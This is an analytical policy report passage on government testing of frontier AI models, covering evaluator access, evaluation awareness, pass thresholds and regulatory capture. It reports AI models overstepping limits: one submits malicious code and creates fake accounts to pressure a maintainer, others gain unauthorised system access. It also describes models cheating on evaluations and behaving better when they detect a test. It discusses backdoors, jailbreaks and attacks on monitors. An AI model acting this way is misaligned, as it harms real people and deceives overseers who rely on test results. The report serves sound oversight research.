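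Besides promising a repair, Anthropic offered the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, staff to work beside its testers, and a "significant compute allocation", meaning computing power for government testing and research. These resources would help future evaluations, whatever one thinks of the June order.

It is much harder to tell whether the public became safer. If Sacks was right about the jailbreak, the order stopped people from using a cyber weapon. If Anthropic was right, attackers could do the same things with models that stayed on sale throughout, and the order mainly left defenders without Fable for 18 days and led to a filter that gets in the way of more programmers. OpenAI's changes are even harder to judge because nobody has described them publicly. Both cases show that pressure can make a developer act quickly, but they don't show that it made the developer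 do the right thing.

The pressure may also make later tests less informative. Amazon's report led to the shutdown of a product in which Amazon had a stake. After seeing this, a company may hesitate to tell officials about a flaw, or may understate it. Rivals, however, have a new reason to report and exaggerate each other's flaws. R Street asked whether the government now has a kill switch for any vulnerability, "regardless of who makes the claim".

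### Acting on findings or pleasing officials

A threat such as an export order can improve an evaluation if it depends on what the testers find, because developers can then avoid the penalty only by making their models safer. If the threat depends on officials' goodwill, a developer can also avoid the penalty by flattering them, hiring people they like or staying quiet in public debates.

The two cases contain signs of both:

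| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted the restriction | A reported jailbreak | The model's general level of cyber ability |
| Treatment of similar models | Models that Anthropic says could do the same stayed on sale | A source said officials were doing this with all models "of that caliber" |
| Published condition for ending it | None | None |
| Testing before it ended | By CAISI | By CAISI |
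| Known changes to the model or its safeguards | A new classifier aimed at the reported technique | "Many changes", not described |

CAISI's involvement in both cases is the best evidence that the findings mattered. The new classifier also addressed the specific complaint against Fable, and a company that only wanted to please officials might not have bothered with that.

Two reported complaints point the other way, because neither has anything to do with whether Fable was dangerous. The source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that, if nobody could make the models impossible to jailbreak, the solution might be an "attitude fix" that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy". Axios also reported irritation within the administration that Anthropic had enlisted a cybersecurity expert whom it viewed as a "radical Democrat".

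The jailbreaks raise a similar doubt. GPT-5.6 went on general sale in July even though UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks of its cyber safeguards and expected to find more. Commerce ordered Fable restricted over a narrow jailbreak, when nobody had reported a universal one. Officials haven't explained the difference, though there may be a good reason for it. Testers may have worked harder on one model than the other, and a jailbreak is worse if the model is more capable. Without an explanation, a third developer couldn't tell from these two cases how strong its safeguards would need to be.

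This uncertainty gives officials a lot of bargaining power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration that can keep a company from earning revenue can extract concessions from it. It cites China, where the government first required AI companies to register their algorithms after release, then began withholding approval until it was satisfied with the models' safety and their conformity with "core socialist values". American officials haven't publicly made any such demand about a model's opinions. But a developer waiting for clearance would find it hard to refuse a private demand, and customers would see only that the launch was late.

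Commerce could make the threat depend more on findings without waiting for Congress. Just Security suggested that Commerce publish guidance on the danger it saw in Anthropic's models and the steps a company must take to remove it. Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The four criteria are how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to discover.

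Such a scale wouldn't have settled the dispute over Fable by itself. On Anthropic's account, the jailbreak would score low on the first criterion because weaker public models could do the same work, while on Sacks's account it would score high. But testers can check which account is right by giving the same task to Fable and a public model and comparing the results. The companies are writing the scale themselves, so it wouldn't limit officials' discretion in the next disputed launch unless the government first adopted it or published its own.

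## The access evaluators need

Comparing two models' answers could settle the dispute over Fable 5's jailbreak, but few questions about a frontier model are that easy to answer. A model may have an ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out, or behave well only because it has detected a test. To check for either, evaluators need access to things that customers never see, such as the model's reasoning, its internal workings and the company's records.

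### What each kind of access shows

| What the evaluator gets | A question it can answer that the row above can't |
|---|---|
| Queries only | Can a customer get the model to write attack code? |
| A version with reduced safeguards | Could the model write the code if nothing blocked it? |
| Visible reasoning and logs | When the model failed, was it unable to do the task or did it hold back? |
| Fine-tuning | Could a thief who retrained the model bring out an ability that prompts don't? |
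| Weights and internals | Did the model treat the task as a test without mentioning it? |
| Training records, staff and company documents | Had the developer trained the model on the test questions? |

The argument against audits that rely on queries alone goes back to Casper and colleagues in 2024. A tester can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Suppose someone has planted a backdoor that makes a model misbehave whenever a prompt contains three particular words in a row. If each word could be any of 10,000 common ones, there are a trillion combinations, and a tester trying a million a day could need 2,700 years to find the right one.

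In July 2026 UK AISI ran cyber tests on Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI found that no real-world harm resulted. The safeguards might have blocked the first step, in which case the testers would have learned nothing about the later ones.

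Logs, the stored records of what a model did, can reveal behaviour that nobody set out to test. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 records of cyber tests, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some records. The company discovered the gap in August, when staff collecting material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, came across the missed records and found a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

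When evaluators fine-tune a model, they train it further on examples they choose. Anyone who stole the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, could do the same, so a test without fine-tuning may understate the danger of a theft.

Internals are the signals that pass through a model while it works. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals indicated it was aware at the time that they were transgressive. A transcript shows the actions but may contain no sign of that awareness. Government testers can study the internals of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 once its developer publishes the weights, so they may be able to examine a Chinese model more deeply than an American one.

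Company documents can answer questions that testing a model can't. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version of Anthropic's report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they had only the report, so they couldn't check it against Anthropic's records.

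Access to documents and staff matters even more if the danger arises before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, points out that some of the worst loss-of-control risks may arise while a developer is using a model internally. These risks also depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A test just before launch comes too late to address risks from earlier internal use, and it doesn't examine the developer's procedures.

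### Three published schemes

The EU has a code of practice that companies can sign to show they are meeting its rules on general-purpose AI. The code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without describing it in detail. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three levels to fill the gap:

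- **AL1** gives evaluators queries, versions with fewer safeguards, snapshots from training, visible reasoning and basic information about the model. They get at least 20 business days, the code's minimum for most evaluations.
- **AL2** adds fine-tuning, the responses of the safety filters, log-probabilities and a detailed description of the developer's own tests.
- **AL3** adds full access to internals, a detailed breakdown of the training data and complete internal test reports, with more than 20 business days to use them.

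Log-probabilities measure how likely a model is to produce each possible next piece of text. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who can only read its answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A tester with the log-probabilities can estimate the risk from far fewer attempts.

Charnock and colleagues think AL1 suits minor updates and that developers could already offer AL2. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full access to internals on a closed model, but they relied on public information and could have missed a confidential government test. They also warn that one kind of access often can't make up for another. A description of the training data won't reveal a backdoor that nobody at the company knows about, and extra documents are little use to testers who have no time to read them.

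*Frontier AI Auditing* uses a scale from AAL-1 to AAL-4 to grade how much confidence an audit can justify. AAL-1 is the best current practice. AAL-2, the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information, relies less on the company's word, and covers the company as a whole as well as its models. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the two highest levels aren't yet feasible. On this view, a government tester today can't be certain that a developer has supplied the version it will sell.

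AEF-1, a standard by Stosz and colleagues (2025), sets minimum conditions for an evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises these conditions as sufficient technical access, computing power, time and "analytic autonomy", meaning control over the evaluation's scope, methods and presentation of results. For technical access, evaluators must at least be able to send the model open-ended queries, and ideally they can examine the model's internals.

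The condition on autonomy matters because an evaluator could have a model's weights and still have no say over what to test. Even a government institute can take part in an evaluation without much control over it. Britain and Singapore led the testing in a joint exercise in 2025. Kenya's AI Safety Institute designed new tasks on fraud and impersonation for the exercise, but Adan and colleagues found no record of the institute running a model.

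### What government testers have had

Published figures for government testing time are rare. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, though elsewhere in the paper they say one week. Either way, it was about a quarter of the European minimum. They argue that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they lack time to design new tests or rerun failed ones.

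The 30-day maximum in Executive Order 14409 comes to about 21 working days, close to the European code's minimum.

Testers also need more time as safeguards improve. A British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Testers who could once find and study many jailbreaks in a week might now manage only a few. But longer tests cause delays, and the developer may change the model while testers are still working on the old version.

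The institutes have had much deeper access to some safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters, details of how the safeguards worked and lists of known weaknesses, for work that led to repairs at both companies. Charnock and colleagues count this towards AL2. UK AISI's work with OpenAI also continued for months, so the week it had with Sonnet 4.5 doesn't represent all its testing.

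Access in 2026 varied from model to model, even at one company. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 to see whether they would sabotage safety research inside an AI company. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had done so. AISI received a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2.

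For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) could query the model and see its reasoning for ten business days. It called its assessment preliminary and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) based its observations on an early snapshot and recorded them on 23 September, almost seven weeks before publishing them. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research but was uncertain, and it referred readers to a later assessment based on "much more internal information".

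Government testers have also been open about some limits. UK AISI expected further testing of GPT-5.6 to find more jailbreaks, so its work couldn't show that the safeguards would hold. When it investigated the Mythos 5 incident, the model's behaviour was harder to interpret because the model often gave bad reasons for believing that the people it attacked were simulated. More time would not have solved this problem.

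### When a model notices the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hide an ability, so the test results may be misleading.

In December 2026, UK AISI reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended rather than what it can do. The finding accompanied UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Earlier that year, Anthropic reported that in about 29% of transcripts Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The two tests differed, so the figures don't measure the size of the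 increase.

The 96% doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 faked its good behaviour 96% of the time, because a model can consider whether it is in a test and decide it isn't, or believe it is and act as it always does. It would help to know how often the model considers this during real work. If that figure were also 96%, the model would have no special reason to behave better in tests.

Anthropic's own measurements are narrower. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the company's system card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, readings of the model's internals linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, the card offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report*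 (August 2026) had already listed among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the sentence, Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice called the results very tentative because the work took a couple of days and the figures come from a single task. Fable 5.2 still cheated on another task, which had flaws a model could exploit but wasn't designed as a trap.

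Those rates show how misleading a clean result could be. Suppose a model cheats in 34% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and 7% when it does. The chance of ten clean runs in a row is under 2% if it suspects nothing and 48% if it recognises the test. Running the test 1,000 times wouldn't solve the problem, because the testers would get a precise estimate of the 7% rate when they need to know the 34% rate.

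Bad behaviour in a test is much stronger evidence. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the conditions of UK AISI's July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that excuses an attack with a bad argument in a test could use the same argument in real life.

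UK AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested but disagree about why newer models did better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have been more aware that they were being tested. Anyone deciding whether to trust them needs to know which explanation is right, and the models' clean results can't settle that.

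Deeper access would help. Testers who can read a model's reasoning can count how often it mentions a test, although they will miss any awareness that the model doesn't put into words. Visible reasoning may also become less useful. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving AI agent and found many of them weakening, some faster than the team expected.

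With access to a model's internals, evaluators can look for test awareness that doesn't appear in its output. They could also try to weaken the internal signal associated with being tested and run the task again. If the model then behaved worse, its earlier good behaviour probably depended partly on detecting the test. This isn't conclusive, because weakening the signal might change other behaviour too, and the model might have other ways to recognise a test. Snapshots from training could show whether a model's behaviour improved before it became good at recognising tests, which is directly relevant to the disagreement between UK AISI and Anthropic.

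Whatever access evaluators have, they can't safely give a model a real chance to attack a hospital. UK AISI has restricted internet access in its cyber tests since the July incident. A sealed network is safer, but a model can probably recognise it as a test more easily. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that testing before release is still necessary but can't be the main means of control. It favours releasing models in stages and monitoring them in use. Monitoring can catch behaviour that a model hides in tests, but only after some users have the model.

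### The developers' case for limits

Developers have good reasons to be careful about granting access. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards for an attack. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and that access to internals might in extreme cases help someone reconstruct its weights. An evaluator who works with several companies might also accidentally carry one company's methods to another.

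UK AISI's July incident showed that a government tester can make serious mistakes too. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the end of September, after restricting internet access, monitoring tests live and reassessing their design. Anthropic's four incidents also happened during tests, on systems that another evaluation partner had misconfigured. A developer could reasonably ask who would be liable if its model harmed a stranger during a government test.

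Most security worries have practical answers. Evaluators can study a model's internals through a controlled connection while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or they can work at the company's offices. Developers can screen the evaluators, give them temporary accounts that show only what they need, and record everything they open. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Other industries already use many of these methods, and CAISI's agreements allow it to test in classified environments. Keeping the weights at the company is probably safer than copying them to a government network, because a copy gives thieves a second target.

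Nondisclosure terms can protect a trade secret, but they protect less against legal exposure. An agreement with CAISI might not stop a court or another agency from demanding the same documents. Anthropic also lost 18 days of Fable sales after Amazon reported a flaw to officials. Companies may therefore be more willing to share a model's internals than their records of its faults. But those records are the quickest way for an evaluator to learn where to look. A written promise from the government to use the records only for safety testing would help, though companies might not believe it after the events of June 2026.

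### Needing the next invitation

According to Adan and colleagues, evaluators who depend on a developer for access face implicit pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardise that access, even if nobody censors them.

This can affect people who care only about safety. Suppose an institute expects to test ten more of a developer's models, and each test does one unit of good. Publishing a harsh finding in full would do two units of good but carry a 25% chance of ending the institute's access. The expected loss of 2.5 units exceeds the gain, so the institute would do better to soften the finding, and readers would have no way to tell that it had.

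METR's terms show how much formal control a developer can have over what evaluators publish. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries of the Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 evaluations, though METR approved the final text. For the review of the risk report, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. Even so, a veto can influence what evaluators write in the first place. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* reports that tensions already exist over publishing the findings of evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed in their companies.

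UK AISI's record is better than we would expect from this argument. It published its account of the Mythos 5 incident on 4 August 2026. Four weeks later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. This was more likely a result of pressure from the US government than punishment for the account. Anthropic had limited the model to American organisations and was working with the US government to widen access, and the Trump administration had reportedly asked developers not to give the institute new models. The institute published more unwelcome findings about Anthropic's models in October and December.

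A developer could remove much of the temptation by agreeing in advance to submit, say, its next five models for at least 20 working days each, and to give up any veto over the findings. It could still break the agreement, but only openly. An institute that had just published a harsh report would no longer have to wonder whether it would see the next model.

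## Which risks are tested and what counts as passing

Even evaluators with all the access they want have to choose which dangers to test for, in which models and at what stage, and someone has to decide which results are unacceptable. The American and British programmes test quite different things, and neither government has published what result would count as a fail.

### Risks and models

Executive Order 14409 covers only advanced cyber capabilities. CAISI has a wider remit, which includes examining rival countries' models for backdoors and "malign foreign influence". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which set out the centre's mission, directed it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" leave room for other risks, but the statement doesn't mention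 loss of control, the danger that people could no longer correct an AI system or shut it down.

UK AISI covers the widest range of risks. *Our Research Agenda*, which it published in May 2025, lists six areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. A separate team studies safeguards. Researchers test for loss of control by breaking it down into smaller abilities. One set of 50 tasks measures whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one task, the model has to smuggle out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without another AI model noticing.

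The programmes also choose models differently. The order applies to models above a classified level of cyber capability, so someone has to measure a model's capability to know whether the order covers it. CAISI tests foreign models and models from companies that have signed agreements. In 2024 the British AI Safety Institute lacked the capacity to test every released model, so it picked those it thought riskiest, based on factors such as the computing power used in training and how widely available the model would be.

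UK AISI also tests models without an invitation from their developers. In 2026 it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because they were contenders for the best open-weight model at cyber tasks. The two models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In October it reported on safeguards for open-weight protein models, which are specialised biology systems that the American order would leave out.

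### Models that stay inside the company

A developer's staff may use a model for months before any customer does, but government access under the order begins 30 days before the planned release to trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*.

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 January, uses it on its own code, and plans to give it to partners on 1 September. The government's access would begin on 2 August at the earliest, after seven months of internal use. Under the draft, it would have begun on 3 June, after five months. If the developer never releases the model, the access period never starts. The developer could ask for an earlier assessment but doesn't have to.

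Internal use can be more dangerous than public use, because a model inside the company may have access to code, monitoring systems and weights that customers can't reach. UK AISI's research agenda proposes testing whether a model could plant flaws in a developer's code without human monitors noticing, or break into its network and steal the weights. In July 2026 the institute described attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally. This is the right kind of test for internal use, but it depends on companies' cooperation, and nobody has promised to run it on every model that staff use. In the United States, NIST, the NSA and CISA have published practices for handling incidents during training, but these are advice to developers, not tests.

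The voluntary agreements could narrow this gap if the testing period began when a model first got access to its developer's own systems. Developers soon abandon many of the models they train, so the rule might apply only to models that outperform the developer's best released model.

### What changed in 2025

Both institutes used to have broader missions. The British institute's founding paper covered biased outputs, privacy harms and effects on democracy. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, promised the institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the most extreme.

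The institute did some of this work itself. In an experiment it reported in February 2024, researchers invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model to recommend careers. The model recommended that a teenager interested in French and history become a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent, but only 13% of the time if they were less affluent. For the teenager with less affluent parents, it usually suggested becoming a historian.

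A year later the technology secretary ruled out that kind of work, telling the chair of Parliament's science committee in a letter that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which his department was addressing through other programmes (Kyle, 2025). He also created a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from. He kept loss of control within its remit, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves".

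Kyle presented this as a clarification, claiming in his statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, made the same point, according to Fortune (2025). The career experiment shows that this wasn't entirely true. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope, and pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. AI Now, an American research institute, saw the AI Security Institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a worrying sign that the government was turning towards military uses of AI, which carry security risks of their own.

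The institute has kept more of its social research than the announcement suggested. It has since studied how chatbots persuade people, whether they mislead voters and why they flatter users. But none of its blog posts between the renaming and late October 2026 mentions bias in the title.

The American mission narrowed further. In 2024 the US institute's work covered risks to "national security, public safety, and individual rights", according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). In March 2025 NIST told scientists working with the institute to remove the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, Biometric Update reported. The June mission statement kept national security but dropped public safety and individual rights. In 2026 NIST took "safety" out of the name of its AI Safety Consortium and refocused it on innovation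 and adoption. The consortium still has six task groups on measurement and evaluation, according to The National (2026).

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, viewed the June change favourably. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented it as the institute continuing its core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from safety to "secure innovation" and called Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory", because he promised both to free innovators from standards and to hold them to national security standards.

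The best defence of the narrower missions is that governments should test what they can measure and others can't. Anyone with a chatbot could repeat the career experiment, but judging whether a model's advice would help someone build a weapon may require secret knowledge. Loss of control is harder to measure, and UK AISI wrote in a job advertisement in early 2026 that researchers' models of that risk were "far less developed" than those for cyber, chemical and biological risks.

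This is a reasonable case for leaving bias to other bodies, provided they test for it. It doesn't justify limiting the American order to cyber capabilities, because judging biological risks also requires secret knowledge, and governments have been testing for them since 2023. It also doesn't justify ignoring loss of control, since a risk can be serious even if nobody can measure it well yet. UK AISI treats loss of control as a research problem, which seems better than waiting for somebody else to develop the tests.

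### The parts of a standard

A standard is a stated test method together with a stated threshold for passing. To be usable, it needs five parts, which are easiest to see in an invented cyber example:

1. **Hazard.** A person with little training uses the model to take over a small company's network.
2. **Test.** The model gets ten attempts at taking over a practice network, with fixed tools and a fixed computing budget.
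3. **Threshold.** A model that would succeed in at least half of its attempts is too dangerous for general release.
4. **Margin for error.** The model counts as over the threshold if its true success rate could plausibly be 50%, even if it succeeded less often in the test.
5. **Consequence.** The developer releases the model only to vetted customers until its safeguards have survived a further test.

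Governments have published only some of these parts:

| Part | Executive Order 14409 | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Advanced cyber capabilities, not described further | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical risks | Six areas, some with example scenarios |
| Test | Classified | Partly public | Partly public |
| Threshold | Classified | None announced | None announced |
| Margin for error | None announced | None announced | Warnings about uncertainty, but no general rule |
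| Consequence | Designation as a covered frontier model | None fixed | None fixed |

The order comes closest to a complete standard, but its threshold determines which models are eligible for voluntary early testing, not which models fail. Designation as a covered model may even help a model spread, because the order also directs officials to help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get access to covered models where appropriate.

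Testers in other countries also often lack the power to act on their findings. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found this to be true of almost every evaluation body in its sample, which covered places with no frontier developer of their own.

### A score without a threshold

UK AISI's April 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview shows what is missing. Taking over The Last Ones, one of the institute's practice networks, requires a 32-step attack that would take a human about 20 hours. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of the institute's results, reports that the model took over the network in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

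Whether Mythos Preview passed depends on the threshold. If no takeovers are allowed, it failed. If takeovers are allowed in up to half of attempts, it appears to have passed. If the limit is an average of 20 steps, it failed and Opus 4.6 passed. UK AISI hadn't published any of these limits, so no one could tell from its result whether the model was safe to release.

Developers made different decisions about models with similar scores. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public, while OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale. According to the research group Epoch AI, some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch hadn't led to a catastrophe. We can't tell from the scores whether Anthropic was too cautious, or whether OpenAI had better safeguards or was lucky.

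The margin of error also matters, because ten attempts are so few. At the usual 95% confidence level, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. Mythos Preview would therefore count as over the threshold under the invented standard above, even though it succeeded less than half the time. Even ten failures in a row wouldn't be very reassuring, because testers need to see 29 in a row to be 95% confident that a model succeeds less than 10% of the time.

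UK AISI found that an agent's measured ability also changes when testers raise the limit on how much computing power it can use. A criminal group that uses more computing power than the testers did might therefore succeed at a task the agent failed in testing. A standard has to state the limit and allow for attackers who would exceed it.

### Why thresholds go out of date

Before April 2025 no model could complete the expert-level tasks in UK AISI's cyber tests. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the tasks models can complete on their own. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

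The length nearly triples in a year on the first estimate and grows almost sixfold on the second. Models would reach a limit set at twice the ability of today's best model in eight months on the first estimate and in less than five on the second.

If a threshold marks a real danger, it shouldn't be raised just because models cross it, but the test behind it may become too easy. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in one of UK AISI's test suites. Such a test can't distinguish a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one. UK AISI has been making its tests harder since 2023, according to its post on Mythos Preview, and The Decoder reported that it was building new ones in which the practice network actively defends itself.

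A threshold can also become less useful as the dangerous ability becomes common. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, anyone will soon be able to download a model that would have crossed last year's limit. Blocking a new commercial model with the same ability would then protect few people, and governments would do better to help potential victims defend themselves.

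### What an update does to a result

A month after the first test, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version took over The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten. No model had solved Cooling Tower before, so this is better evidence of improvement than the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones. That rise could be luck, since chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time. Anyone who relied on the first result would have underestimated the newer version, which has the same name.

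*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends that a finding apply only to the version, components, tools and controls that the evaluators assessed. If the developer updates the model, evaluators should review the finding.

Some updates undermine a result more than others. Training and new tools can add abilities, so a model's earlier failure to break into a network offers little reassurance after an update, but a model that succeeded before probably still can. A new filter can make a safeguard test out of date without changing what the underlying model can do. After Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, Amazon's jailbreak was no longer a good guide to the product's safeguards, but it still showed what the model could do without the new filter.

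Repeating every test after every update would overwhelm the institutes. They could adapt an approach that the US Food and Drug Administration uses for AI devices that change after approval. Under its "predetermined change control plans", which Rost describes, the manufacturer sets out in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will check them. An AI developer and an institute could similarly agree which updates require a full retest and which require only a repeat of the hardest tasks.

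The comparison is limited because most approved medical AI does one narrow job, and the agency had authorised no generative AI devices when Rost wrote. Training a general-purpose model to write better code may also make it better at hacking, so a short retest should include abilities that the developer didn't mean to change.

### Is the science ready?

A common objection to enforceable standards is that the tests aren't good enough. The British institute wrote in 2024 that the field had "virtually no established standards of best practice". In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so a high score may reflect cheating rather than skill. Its researchers have warned that "no single benchmark result" is a precise measure of capability. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. If a law automatically blocked any model above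 a certain score, a bad test could keep a useful product off the market or let a dangerous one through.

*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes introducing obligations gradually. A standards body would separate the questions evaluators can already answer reliably from those they can't, and add requirements as methods improved. Evaluators would have to disclose when no reliable method existed. A provisional cyber threshold could expire after six months, so that officials would have to review it before it became badly out of date.

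Officials could raise a provisional threshold whenever a popular model was about to cross it. This would be harder if they announced each change before testing the next model.

Governments also make decisions about models while the science is immature, as the Commerce Department did when it restricted Fable 5. With even a rough public limit, Anthropic would have known what it had to fix.

The case for provisional thresholds is therefore strong for cyber capabilities, where testers can repeat an attack on a practice network and count the successes. It is much weaker for loss of control, where researchers are still working out what to measure. The consequences of a result should also depend on how reliable the test is. A doubtful result could lead to two more weeks of testing, which would do little harm if the result were wrong, but a ban would require much better evidence. For Mythos Preview,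 30 more attempts might have been enough to settle whether it met the invented standard. If it had kept succeeding three times in ten, the plausible range for its true success rate would have narrowed to between 17% and 47%, all of it below the standard's limit of half.

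## The government's own interests in the result

Until governments publish thresholds, an official has to judge whether a model that takes over a network in three of ten attempts is alarming or acceptable. That official works for a government that promotes AI companies, buys from them and sometimes fights them in court, so outsiders have reason to wonder whether the judgment rests only on the test results.

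### Interest, bias and capture

An evaluator has an interest in a result if it gains or loses depending on the outcome. It is biased if its findings lean in one direction for reasons other than the evidence. It is captured if it regularly serves an outside party, such as the industry it examines, at the public's expense.

The Minerals Management Service, which inspected American offshore oil rigs until 2010, had an obvious interest in more drilling because it also collected billions of dollars a year in royalties from oil companies. That interest alone didn't make its inspections wrong. But in 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that staff in one office had accepted gifts from oil companies, and that one inspector had inspected four of a company's platforms while negotiating a job with that company and found no violations. Such conduct is a sign of capture, especially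 if managers tolerate it.

Testers can be biased without having an interest in the result. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, the testers who wrongly flagged a disfavoured firm's models more often than other firms' models were biased, even if their only motive was dislike of the firm.

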